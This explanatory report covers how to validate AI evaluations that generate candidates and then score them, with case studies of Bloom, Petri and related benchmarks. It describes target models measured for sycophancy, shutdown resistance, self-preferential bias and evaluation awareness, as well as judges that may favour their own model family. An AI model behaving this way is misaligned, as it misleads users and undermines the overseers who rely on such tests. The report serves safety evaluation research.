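# Validating AI evaluations that generate candidate behaviours and then score them

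## How a two-stage evaluation works and where its errors arise

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The simplest kind asks a model a fixed list of questions and compares its answers with an answer key. Some tasks can't have a key, because nobody can list in advance every good research proposal or every conversation in which a chatbot would flatter its user. Many evaluations therefore work in two stages. First, a model or a procedure produces items such as answers, test scenarios, transcripts or hypotheses. Then a scoring method rates or ranks them.

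The generator produces the items, and the scorer rates or ranks them. A scorer can be a human expert, a program that runs tests, a formula, or a language model prompted with a grading instruction, which is usually called a judge. The items that the generator passes to the scorer for one task form the candidate pool. Some evaluations also have a target model, the model whose behaviour is being studied. When a chatbot answers exam questions and a judge marks the answers, the chatbot is both the generator and the target. In other designs, one model invents a scenario, the target model acts in it, and a judge reads the transcript.

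In *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, Maiorano (2026) built a small two-stage pipeline in which a language model plays the user of a software product and writes structured feedback on it. The pipeline samples two candidate reports and keeps one. Maiorano compared several ways of choosing between them, while keeping the generator's task the same. In one version, a judge sees both reports together and picks the better one. In another, the judge scores each report separately against a rubric, and the program keeps the one with the higher score. Maiorano proposed this version because a judge that reads candidates side by side may anchor on its early impressions. Another version has no judge and chooses using simple heuristics, such as word overlap with the text on the screen.

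Evaluators use these pipelines mainly to select a candidate or to estimate a rate, and errors arise differently in each case. In selection, the scorer picks the candidate it rates highest, and the evaluator cares how good that candidate is. In rate estimation, the scorer flags each item that shows some behaviour, and the evaluator reports the share of items flagged. Bloom, the behavioural safety evaluation in the next section, estimates a rate.

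### Selection: the generation gap and the selection gap

Suppose every candidate has a true quality between 0 and 100, which the scorer can only estimate. Write U for the quality of the best possible candidate, P for the best candidate in the pool, and S for the candidate that the scorer picks. The total shortfall is U − S. Adding and subtracting P splits it in two:

U − S = (U − P) + (P − S)

The generation gap, U − P, is how far the best candidate in the pool falls short of the best possible one. The selection gap, P − S, is how far the selected candidate falls short of the best one in the pool. Neither gap can be negative.

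Take two generators that hand four candidates each to the same scorer, and let the best possible quality be 100.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50, 62, 70, 90 | 60, 64, 66, 68 |
| Best in pool | 90 | 68 |
| Scorer's pick | 62 | 66 |
| Generation gap | 10 | 32 |
| Selection gap | 28 | 2 |
| Total shortfall | 38 | 34 |

Generator B wins by four points, 66 to 62, although A's pool holds the best candidate by a wide margin. A perfect scorer would put A ahead, 90 to 68. A scorer that picked at random would also favour A on average, since A's candidates average 68 and B's average 64.5. An end-to-end check, which tests only the pipeline's final output against a known answer, would return just the 66 and the 62. An evaluator who concluded from those two numbers that B is the better generator would be right for this scorer but wrong for most others.

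The small selection gap on B's pool is weak evidence that the scorer selects well. B's candidates are so close together that even the worst possible pick would lose only eight points, against forty for A. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) states the general rule in a proof about systems that choose among algorithms: one system's end-to-end advantage over another equals its advantage under perfect selection minus the amount by which its selection gap exceeds the other's. A's advantage over B is therefore 22 − 26 = −4 points.

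*From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) derives the same split for self-driving planners, which propose a set of trajectories and then score them. The split implies that improving the scorer cannot reduce the generation gap if the set stays fixed. Measuring that gap requires a reference for the best possible trajectory from outside the set, and Wu had none for the planner studied, which proposed 32 trajectories per scene. Wu could therefore calculate the loss relative to the best of the 32, but not the generation gap.

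Reducing a scorer's error does not guarantee better picks. In Wu's experiments, the error of one component of the scorer fell from 0.705 to 0.530, but the driving score of the chosen trajectories slipped from 0.963 to 0.961. A change in scores matters only when it changes which candidate ranks first. One recalibrated scorer changed the choice in 4 of 64 scenes. Three of those switches were between trajectories with equal driving scores, and the fourth raised the driving score by less than 0.01.

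Programming tasks make both gaps measurable, because hidden tests determine whether a patch is correct. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-5.4 nano to write eight patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. At least one patch was correct on 79.0% of tasks. Their scorer, which combined model-based critics with pairwise comparisons, selected a correct patch on 76.4%. The generation gap was therefore 21.0 percentage points and the selection gap 2.6, so in nearly nine in ten failures, none of the eight patches was correct.

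Scoring can also cause substantial error. In a pool of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, at least one patch was correct on 79.2% of tasks, but the scorer selected a correct patch on only 67.0%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues then kept the pool fixed and gave the scorer access to the code repository, which raised the result to 69.6% and left a selection gap of 9.6 points. Since the candidates had not changed, the 2.6-point gain came from the scorer's extra information.

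Enlarging the pool shrinks the generation gap only up to a point. Going from eight GPT-5.4 nano patches to sixteen raised the share of tasks with at least one correct patch from 79.0% to just 79.2%. Some tasks may lie in a blind spot, where the generator has no chance of producing a correct answer however often it tries. A larger pool also doesn't by itself make a correct candidate easier to identify. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyses this problem for majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer in the pool. As samples accumulate, the pool becomes more likely to contain a correct answer, but the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

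### How well a scorer orders a pool

Selection depends on order, so evaluators often test a scorer by comparing its ranking with a trusted one. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). Without ties, the formula for n items is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose human experts rank five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks the same answers 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the answers are out by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Despite this high correlation, the judge would have picked the experts' second choice. The ranks don't show how much worse that answer is than the experts' first choice.

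A planning experiment shows how much ranking agreement and the quality of the scorer's pick can differ. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Their scorer was a world model, a network that predicts where a sequence of actions will take the robot, and it ranked plans by their predicted distance from the current goal, with the smallest distance ranked best. At 300 saved moments, they took eight candidate plans from each of three generators, ranked them with the scorer, and then executed every plan from the same starting state to see where the robot actually ended up.

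| Source of the candidate plans | Spearman correlation, predicted and real error | Scorer picks the best of eight (chance: 12.5%) | Real error of the picked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that keeps adjusting actions to lower predicted error | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Generator trained to propose plans towards the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

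The scorer ranked the recorded actions more accurately than the other two sets of candidates, but its picks from them were the worst of the three. The retrieval step had matched only the robot's starting situation and ignored the goal, so the scorer had poor candidates to choose from. It ranked the search results no better than chance, yet its picks from them had a smaller error than its picks from the recorded actions. Anyone who validated only the scorer, by its correlation, would have preferred the wrong generator.

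The near-zero correlation has a separate explanation. The search used the world model's predictions to construct its plans, so it tended to find plans for which those predictions were too optimistic. In a related test on 720 states, real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten search steps and was 23.4 after ninety, while predicted error kept falling. When a generator optimises against its own scorer, the scores can become uninformative.

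Liu and colleagues describe the outcome of a pick as the best result available in the pool plus the extra cost of choosing another plan, which is the split above with costs in place of qualities. They do not measure the two parts separately, but they give a bound on the extra cost. Let each plan's predicted cost equal its true cost minus an error e. The scorer picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so the pick's predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best plan. It follows that

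true cost of pick − true cost of best plan ≤ e(pick) − e(best plan)

and the right-hand side cannot exceed the range of errors across the pool. An error common to all candidates cancels out. In the example with generator A, a scorer that rated everything 20 points too high would still pick the 90. To pass it over for the 62, the scorer must misjudge the two by amounts at least 28 points apart.

Because the bound depends on errors across one particular pool, a scorer tested on one generator's candidates may behave differently on another's. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) found this in scorers that check statements about videos. On the same 400 videos, the choice of scorer depended on whether the false statements flatly denied an event or were matched in content to the true statement. The matched statements are closer to the mistakes that generators make, which is a reason to test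 a scorer on candidates like those it will score in use.

### Estimating a rate

An error that affects the scores of all transcripts equally still distorts the estimated rate of a behaviour, even if it doesn't change which transcripts are selected. For example, if a judge is too quick to see flattery in every transcript, its ranking of them may not change, but the share it flags will be too high.

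Two numbers describe a scorer that gives yes-or-no labels. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The flagged items consist of true cases caught and non-cases flagged by mistake, so

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives this form of the formula for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. The formula applies equally to judges that flag a behaviour.

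Suppose a target model shows the behaviour in 200 of 1,000 transcripts. A judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9 would flag 180 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800, for a measured rate of 26%. A second model might show the behaviour in only 100 of 1,000 transcripts, while the judge's specificity on them is 0.81, perhaps because the model's style resembles the behaviour. With the same sensitivity, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 true cases and 171 of the other 900, again about 26%. The evaluation would give both models about the same rate, although the first shows the behaviour twice as often. About 69% of the flags would be correct for the first model and about 34% for the second, but evaluators would have to check flagged transcripts by hand to find this out.

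Rearranging the formula makes the distortion easier to read:

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term is the measured rate for a target model that never shows the behaviour, which is 10% when both values are 0.9. The bracketed term, known as Youden's J, shrinks real differences. Here it is 0.8, so a true difference of ten points is measured as eight. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that low true rates are overestimated and high ones underestimated. Many safety evaluations look for rare behaviours, for which false alarms can make up almost the whole measured rate. With the same values, a true rate of 1% is measured as 10.8%, and more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

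The formula can also be inverted to calculate the true rate from the measured one. This correction matters in the later case of agents audited for policy violations. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's labels as correct or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts, without modelling the judge's uncertainty.

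Unequal error rates across target models occur in practice and can reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with a known answer key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate according to the key, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and those of a second judge put it 11.5 points behind. For Mistral Large, Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. The confidence intervals around both wrong estimates excluded zero, so an evaluator without the answer key would have seen no statistical sign of the error. Schultzberg (2026) notes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that when a judge treats two versions of a system differently, adding tasks only makes the biased estimate more precise.

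The generator also affects the rate estimate, but the formula doesn't account for this because its "true rate" is the rate among the items the generator supplied. Even with a flawless scorer, the estimate will be far above the rate ordinary users would meet if the generator writes unusually provocative scenarios, and it will be zero if the generator never produces the situations that trigger the behaviour. Checking the scorer against human labels would reveal neither problem, since people would be labelling the same scenarios.

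### Agreement with human labels

To measure a scorer's sensitivity and specificity, evaluators need items with known correct labels, which in practice mostly come from people. Published checks often reduce the comparison between scorer and human to one number. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items to which both give the same label. Some of that agreement is due to chance. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models this by assuming that a judge applies the grading criteria with some probability and otherwise guesses, sometimes correctly.

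Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Suppose a human flags 40 of 100 transcripts and a judge flags 50, with 35 flagged by both and 45 by neither. They agree on 80% of transcripts. If both had flagged at random with those frequencies, they would be expected to agree on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

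When a label is rare, raw agreement can be high while kappa is low. Suppose a human and a judge each flag 5 of 100 transcripts but have only one in common. They disagree on eight transcripts and agree on the other 92. Chance agreement is already 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. The judge has found one of the five transcripts the human flagged. A judge that never flagged anything would reach 95% raw agreement, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be 0.

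Kappa has a weakness too, because it changes with how common the label is even when the scorer stays the same. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a kappa of about 0.72 when 20% of items are true cases and about 0.14 when 1% are. A kappa measured on a balanced test set can therefore overstate how well a scorer will do when it looks for something rare. Kappa also doesn't show whether the scorer flags too much or too little, which is information the rate formula requires. Sensitivity and specificity, reported separately, are more useful for estimating rates.

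Human labels are imperfect, so how well a judge can be expected to agree with them depends on the human ceiling, the level at which human raters agree with one another. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.65 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.6 with either of them is doing about as well as can be expected, but the same 0.6 would be poor on a task where experts reach 0.95.

Agreement on single items also differs from agreement on which system is better. Schultzberg calls the first output-level validity and the second cross-system validity. A judge can mislabel many individual answers and still rank ten models correctly if its errors fall evenly across them, but in Fiedler's biology questions the errors fell unevenly.

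### Three questions for the cases

The eight cases that follow range from behavioural safety tests to scientific hypotheses, and they bear on three questions:

1. Does each stage need its own validation, or can a check on one stage, or on the final output, stand in for the other?
2. How often is the model that generates best also the model that scores best?
3. How do researchers test automated scores against human judgement, and how close do the scores come to the human ceiling?

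## Bloom: checking each stage of a behavioural safety evaluation

In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that measures how often a language model shows a chosen behaviour, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown. The user describes the behaviour in ordinary language, and Bloom writes test scenarios, runs them on the target model and uses a judge model to score the transcripts. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared the judge's scores with human labels, swapped the models that write and run the scenarios, and checked whether the whole pipeline could tell deliberately altered models from ordinary ones.

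### From a description to a rate

A Bloom evaluation starts from a seed, a configuration file that holds the description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the choice of model for each role. Four stages follow:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples, then writes an account of how the behaviour works and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. Ideation: a model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target's standing instructions (its system prompt) and any tools the target can use.
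3. Rollout: a model plays the user and invents the tools' responses while the target model answers. The conversation ends at a set number of turns, or earlier if the behaviour appears.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and also for secondary qualities such as realism. A meta-judge then reads the scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole set.

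The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more. For the first published results, Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 rollouts for each of 16 models on four behaviours, with Claude Opus 4.1 in every role except the target's. On delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions), Anthropic reported rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

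Bloom's generator includes the ideation model, the rollout model and the target, since all three shape the transcripts. Bloom has no selection gap because it estimates a rate rather than selecting the highest-scoring candidate.

### Forty transcripts and eleven judges

While developing Bloom, Gupta and colleagues read transcripts, noted where the judge went wrong and revised its instructions. After settling on a final version, they scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them too. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours and varied in target model, conversation length and setting. The table shows six of the Spearman correlations that Anthropic published, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample size.

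| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.51 |

The intervals use Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

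z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.293 and its standard error is 0.164. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives 0.971 and 1.616, which convert back to correlations of 0.75 and 0.92. The method is only approximate for rank correlations. The intervals for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 overlap, but both judges scored the same transcripts, so the difference between them is more certain than the overlap suggests.

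Part of the Claude models' lead may come from the prompts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they refined the prompts using the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models. A judge from another company might do better with prompts adapted to its own mistakes. Gupta and colleagues consider most of the 11 models acceptable but single out o4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as less suitable.

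The choice of transcripts also favours a high correlation. Gupta and colleagues drew them from across the range of scores, and a judge can order such a sample fairly well just by separating blatant cases of the behaviour from transcripts without it. The same judge would probably show a lower correlation on a set where nearly every transcript deserves a 1, 2 or 3. Gupta and colleagues also do not report how closely different people agreed on the scores, so the 0.86 cannot be compared with agreement between humans.

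The elicitation rate depends on how many scores reach a threshold, so a judge can rank transcripts exactly as people do and still produce a different rate. Suppose people score five transcripts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge scores them 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The rankings are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but with a threshold of 7, the elicitation rate is 20% by the human scores and 60% by the judge's.

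Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. The few cases where one scored low and the other high came from jargon-heavy transcripts or different readings of borderline behaviour, with no systematic pattern. This is better evidence for the elicitation rate than the correlation, but they do not report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold of 7. Forty transcripts would be too few to estimate either precisely anyway. If 20 were true cases and the judge caught 18, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 70% to 97%. With only three or four transcripts per behaviour, the sample is far too small to show whether the judge scores sabotage as accurately as flattery.

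### Scoring the same transcript repeatedly

A judge can give the same transcript a 5 on one reading and an 8 on the next. To measure this, Gupta and colleagues had each judge score the same transcripts five times, using 50 transcripts from each of three evaluation sets. The Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on self-preservation and on reasoning unfaithfulness, where a model's stated reasoning doesn't match what it does. GPT-5's scores also varied more without extended reasoning and on transcripts with higher average scores.

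Sonnet 4 was the most consistent judge, but three other judges' scores came closer to the human ones. Random variation is easier to fix than a consistent error, because an evaluator can average several scores for each transcript, which Bloom allows. Random variation also lowers a judge's correlation with the human scores, so averaging might close some of the gap between GPT-5's scores and the human ones.

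Gupta and colleagues also checked the meta-judge, using a setting that controls how varied the scenarios are. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ones plus four small variations on each. They generated six sets with different settings. The meta-judge was not given the settings, but its diversity ratings followed them closely. Its written reports are harder to assess. It reported "systematic flattery behavior" for a model instructed to flatter users and "significant flattery tendencies" for the same model without the instruction, so a reader with only one of these reports could not tell whether the model had been given the instruction.

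### How Petri checks its judge

Petri, a companion tool that Anthropic released two months before Bloom, tests for a wide range of misbehaviour instead of one kind. The user writes instructions for a scenario, an "auditor" model conducts the conversation with the target, and a judge scores the transcript on 36 dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) checked the judge mainly by comparing it with other judges. Anthropic paired five models as auditors with the same five as judges, and ran the 25 combinations on 14 target models with 111 scenario instructions.

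Of the judges, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed most closely on how misaligned the transcripts were. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed fairly well with both the Claude and the OpenAI judges. In preliminary tests, two sets of scores from the same judge typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, which limits how strongly a judge's scores can be expected to correlate with any others. If a judge's repeated scores correlate at 0.8, classical test theory puts that limit at about √0.8, or 0.89.

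Comparing the judges' scores for each target suggested that GPT-5 may favour models from its own family. It rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its scores were closer to theirs on targets from other companies. o4-mini gave lower scores to all targets, mostly choosing either 1 or 10, and Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge. Without human labels, the comparison cannot show whether GPT-5 was too lenient towards OpenAI's models or the other judges were too harsh. Judges would also agree with one another if they made the same mistakes. Anthropic reports no comparison with a human-labelled set for Petri and recommends that users calibrate the judge on transcripts they have reviewed themselves.

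The same concern applies to Bloom's published results, in which Opus 4.1 judged every target and the Claude models had the lowest rates overall. The 40-transcript check pooled targets from different model families, so it doesn't give separate error rates for Claude and non-Claude transcripts.

### Changing the model that writes the scenarios

To see how much the ideation model matters, Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 single-question scenarios that test for political bias. They then varied the model and its settings, repeating each experiment three times. Another model classified the questions by topic, type and political charge. The topics barely changed, but the charge did:

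| Change to the ideation stage | Effect on the questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as the writer | Almost all politically neutral |
| Grok 4 as the writer | More questions with a Democratic slant than any other model wrote |
| Kimi K2 as the writer | Markedly more questions with a conservative slant |
| Two charged examples in the seed, one from each side | More charged questions on both sides |
| Web search, with the two US parties' websites suggested | Mostly neutral questions about policy |

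Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 also tended to ask for the target's opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 tended to ask about policy. The report's main text says that reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but its appendix says that switching off extended reasoning balanced the questions almost perfectly across the political spectrum.

A target model that stays neutral on dry policy questions but takes sides on charged ones would look much less biased if GPT-5 wrote the questions than if Grok 4 did. Gupta and colleagues analysed only the questions, so the experiment does not show how much the choice of writer would change the measured bias. It also gives no reason to prefer one writer over another, since nobody established which mix of questions is right.

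Testing coverage in this sense would require a reference from outside the pipeline, such as a sample of real conversations. Gupta and colleagues did not do this, and they expect Bloom's scenarios to differ from those in existing benchmarks. The users and tool responses are simulated, and several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly indicated during the tests that they were being evaluated. Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the seed with every result so that others can reproduce it.

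Making scenarios more realistic can change the measured rate in unintended ways. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers rewrote scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, the two changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several target models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some missed the planted opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and sat among mundane material, rather than because they behaved better. The developers reached this explanation by reading the transcripts, and a check of the judge's labels would not have caught the problem.

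### Changing the model that plays the user

The rollout experiment isolates one part of the generator. Gupta and colleagues took three quirks, such as a tone that grows steadily peppier during a conversation, and used Opus 4.1 to write 50 scenarios for each. Four rollout models then ran the same scenarios on a model instructed to show the quirk and on its ordinary counterpart. Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts.

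The gap between the two versions' average scores depended heavily on the rollout model. For the increasing pep quirk, it was only about 1 point with GPT-5 but about 6 with the others. Opus 4.1 produced the largest gap across the three quirks. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was barely peppier than the ordinary one.

The scenarios and judge were the same throughout, so the difference must come from GPT-5's conversations or from how the judge scored them. GPT-5 may have failed to bring out the quirk, or Opus 4.1 may score transcripts less accurately when another company's model wrote the user's side. Gupta and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy separately for each rollout model. Human labels on a sample of transcripts from each of the four models would distinguish between the two explanations.

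Opus 4.1 thus came first both as a rollout model and as a judge. In this case the best generator was also the best scorer, but the evidence is weak because Opus 4.1 also wrote the scenarios and judged the rollouts. Gupta and colleagues do suggest that different models suit different roles, and they say that GPT-5 excels at simulating complex technical environments such as coding tasks. They present this as an anecdotal impression and report no experiment that measures it.

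### Testing Bloom on deliberately altered models

Nobody knows how often a production model flatters its users, so Gupta and colleagues created models that they had reason to expect would give a particular result. They took ten quirks from earlier Anthropic work and, for each, wrote a system prompt instructing a Claude model to show it. Safety researchers call models deliberately altered in this way "model organisms". For comparison, they used an ordinary model, usually Sonnet 4, or Sonnet 3.7 where Sonnet 4 was already known to have the quirk. The rollout model and judge did not see the instruction. Each version went through three sets of 50 rollouts, both with and without example transcripts.

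Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks, and the examples made no noticeable difference. In Anthropic's published figures, the rate of defending the dignity of inanimate objects rose from near 0% in the ordinary model to around 70% in the altered one. The rate of deferring to users who are wrong rose from about 0% to 43–45%.

The tenth quirk was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the ordinary model scored about 65% and the altered one about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the altered one. The judge had flagged real self-promotion, and the mistake was assuming that the instruction would create a difference. They describe a manual review only for the quirk that failed. Reviewing the other nine could have shown whether the judge had also flagged behaviour that was in those transcripts.

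An evaluation can pass this end-to-end check even with a poor judge. Suppose an altered model shows a quirk in 90% of rollouts and the ordinary one in 5%, and the judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is only 0.4 for both. The measured gap would be 34 points instead of the true 85. With 50 rollouts per model, the standard error of that gap is at most 10 points, so the evaluation would still distinguish the models. The same judge would reduce a 10-point difference between two production models to 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The test was also easier than a search for an unknown tendency because the same description was used to instruct the altered model and to specify what Bloom should look for.

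Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on subtler differences, using an existing evaluation in which Anthropic had ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour an option linked to themselves when asked to judge impartially. Bloom reproduced the ranking, although they had seeded it with examples that mirrored the earlier test. They then changed the settings and used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the resulting rankings agreed. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the conversation length. When they varied the reasoning effort of Bloom's own models, it was 0.38, a level that chance could easily produce with so few models. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

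### Tests of Bloom by other groups

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) also changes only the rollout stage. Its extension, WILT, lets the model that plays the user revise its strategy after seeing the scores of earlier attempts. WILT also steers the target's choice of words by combining the target's normal next-word probabilities with those it produces when prompted to show the behaviour. Skapars and Manino tested four small open models on eight behaviours, using the same scenarios, judge and amount of computing time for WILT and standard Bloom. The average score was higher with WILT in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

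WILT also changed how the models ranked. Standard Bloom made Qwen3.5-4B look safer than Llama-3.2-3B by over 30 points on a 100-point scale for delusion reinforcement, self-harm encouragement and dangerous medical advice, but under WILT the two looked equally unsafe. The two methods measure different things, so neither ranking is simply correct. Skapars and Manino say that WILT measures how readily a behaviour can be drawn out, which may differ from how often it occurs in use. In a test with single replies, standard Bloom needed between 11 and 898 samples to match the score of one steered sample.

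WILT uses the judge's scores to guide its search, so it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the maze robot's search exploited its world model. Skapars and Manino had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescore the transcripts, and the steered methods still led by about 40 points for self-harm encouragement. They call the agreement between the two judges almost perfect, but they did not compare either judge with human labels. They also checked for false alarms, without generating new transcripts, by applying each behaviour's judge to the transcripts produced for the other behaviours. Most judges flagged little outside their own behaviour, but the one for delusion reinforcement flagged too much, probably because its criteria were too loose.

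Human labels play a larger part in *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), which adapts Bloom to scenarios set in 12 countries and chooses a model for each role separately. Three people compared pairs of scenarios from six models and preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 80% of its comparisons. To choose a model to play the user, the researchers looked for the highest average behaviour score. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.32 and Gemini 3 Flash 4.09, but they chose Gemini because it cost far less. This criterion is ambiguous, because a simulated user can also raise the score by pressuring the target or confusing the judge. Bloom's comparison of altered and ordinary models guards against this better, because inflated scores for both versions don't widen the gap between them.

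To test the judge, Ayad and colleagues collected 1,860 labels from 60 people, five per country, on whether short example dialogues showed a behaviour fully, partly or not at all. They measured each judge model's agreement with the majority label using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Opus 4.5 scored 0.633 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.631, and Gemini's label matched the majority's in 67.7% of cases. On four of the 11 questions behind the dialogues, the majorities in different countries gave opposite answers, and the judges did best in countries where the annotators agreed most with one another. Some of these behaviours may therefore have no single correct label. The result may also not carry over to full transcripts, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues and they were much shorter than many Bloom rollouts.

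In the main experiment, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the scenarios named no country, and 2.72 across the 12 countries. Context made a large difference, though the first average comes from only nine rollouts. Ayad and colleagues added cultural context to the judging as well as to the scenarios, so the drop may not come entirely from the target's behaviour. The Claude models again had the best scores overall, this time with a judge from Google, so a judge's bias towards its own model family is unlikely to fully explain their low rates in the original results.

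Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. In a rebuilt version of Bloom, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, users assign separate models to write the scenarios, conduct the conversations and judge them. The judge also scores how realistic each scenario is and whether the target seems aware of the test. The documentation's example uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, which did not exist when Gupta and colleagues labelled their 40 transcripts.

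## AlignEval: ranking the same chat models as generators and as scorers

In Bloom's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 came first both as the simulated user and as the judge, but one model is weak evidence about models in general. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked a group of chat models as generators and as judges, and the correlation between the two rankings reached 0.97. They then built AlignEval, a benchmark that estimates how good a model's answers are by testing how well it judges other answers.

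### Two rankings from one oracle

Both rankings use a preference oracle, a person or model whose verdicts count as correct. For the generator ranking, the oracle compares the models' answers to a set of instructions, and models whose answers win more often rank higher. For the scorer ranking, each model compares pairs of answers that the oracle has already compared, and models that agree with the oracle more often rank higher. Generation-evaluation consistency is the correlation between the two:

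consistency = Spearman correlation (ranks as generators, ranks as scorers)

The measure describes a group of models. The group can be highly consistent if better generators tend to be better scorers, even when a single model contradicts itself, for example by rejecting its own answer when checking it later.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the oracle. The instructions came from the benchmarks AlpacaEval, which has 805 fairly open-ended requests, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder and more technical ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, judging each pair in both orders. Each model's score as a generator was its win rate. All 15 models then judged the same pairs, and each model's score as a scorer was its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

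The consistency was 0.839 on AlpacaEval, 0.939 on WildBench and 0.971 on Arena-Hard, the three sets of instructions. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.971 means that the squared rank differences add up to 16. The best generator could still be only the fourth-best scorer, because its difference of three places would contribute 9 and the three models that move up one place would contribute 3 more, for a total of 12.

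### How the oracle affects the correlation

GPT-4o often changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Liu and colleagues removed the pairs where this happened from the scorer test, and the correlations depend heavily on that step.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| Consistency after removal | 0.839 | 0.971 |
| Consistency without removal | 0.743 | 0.793 |

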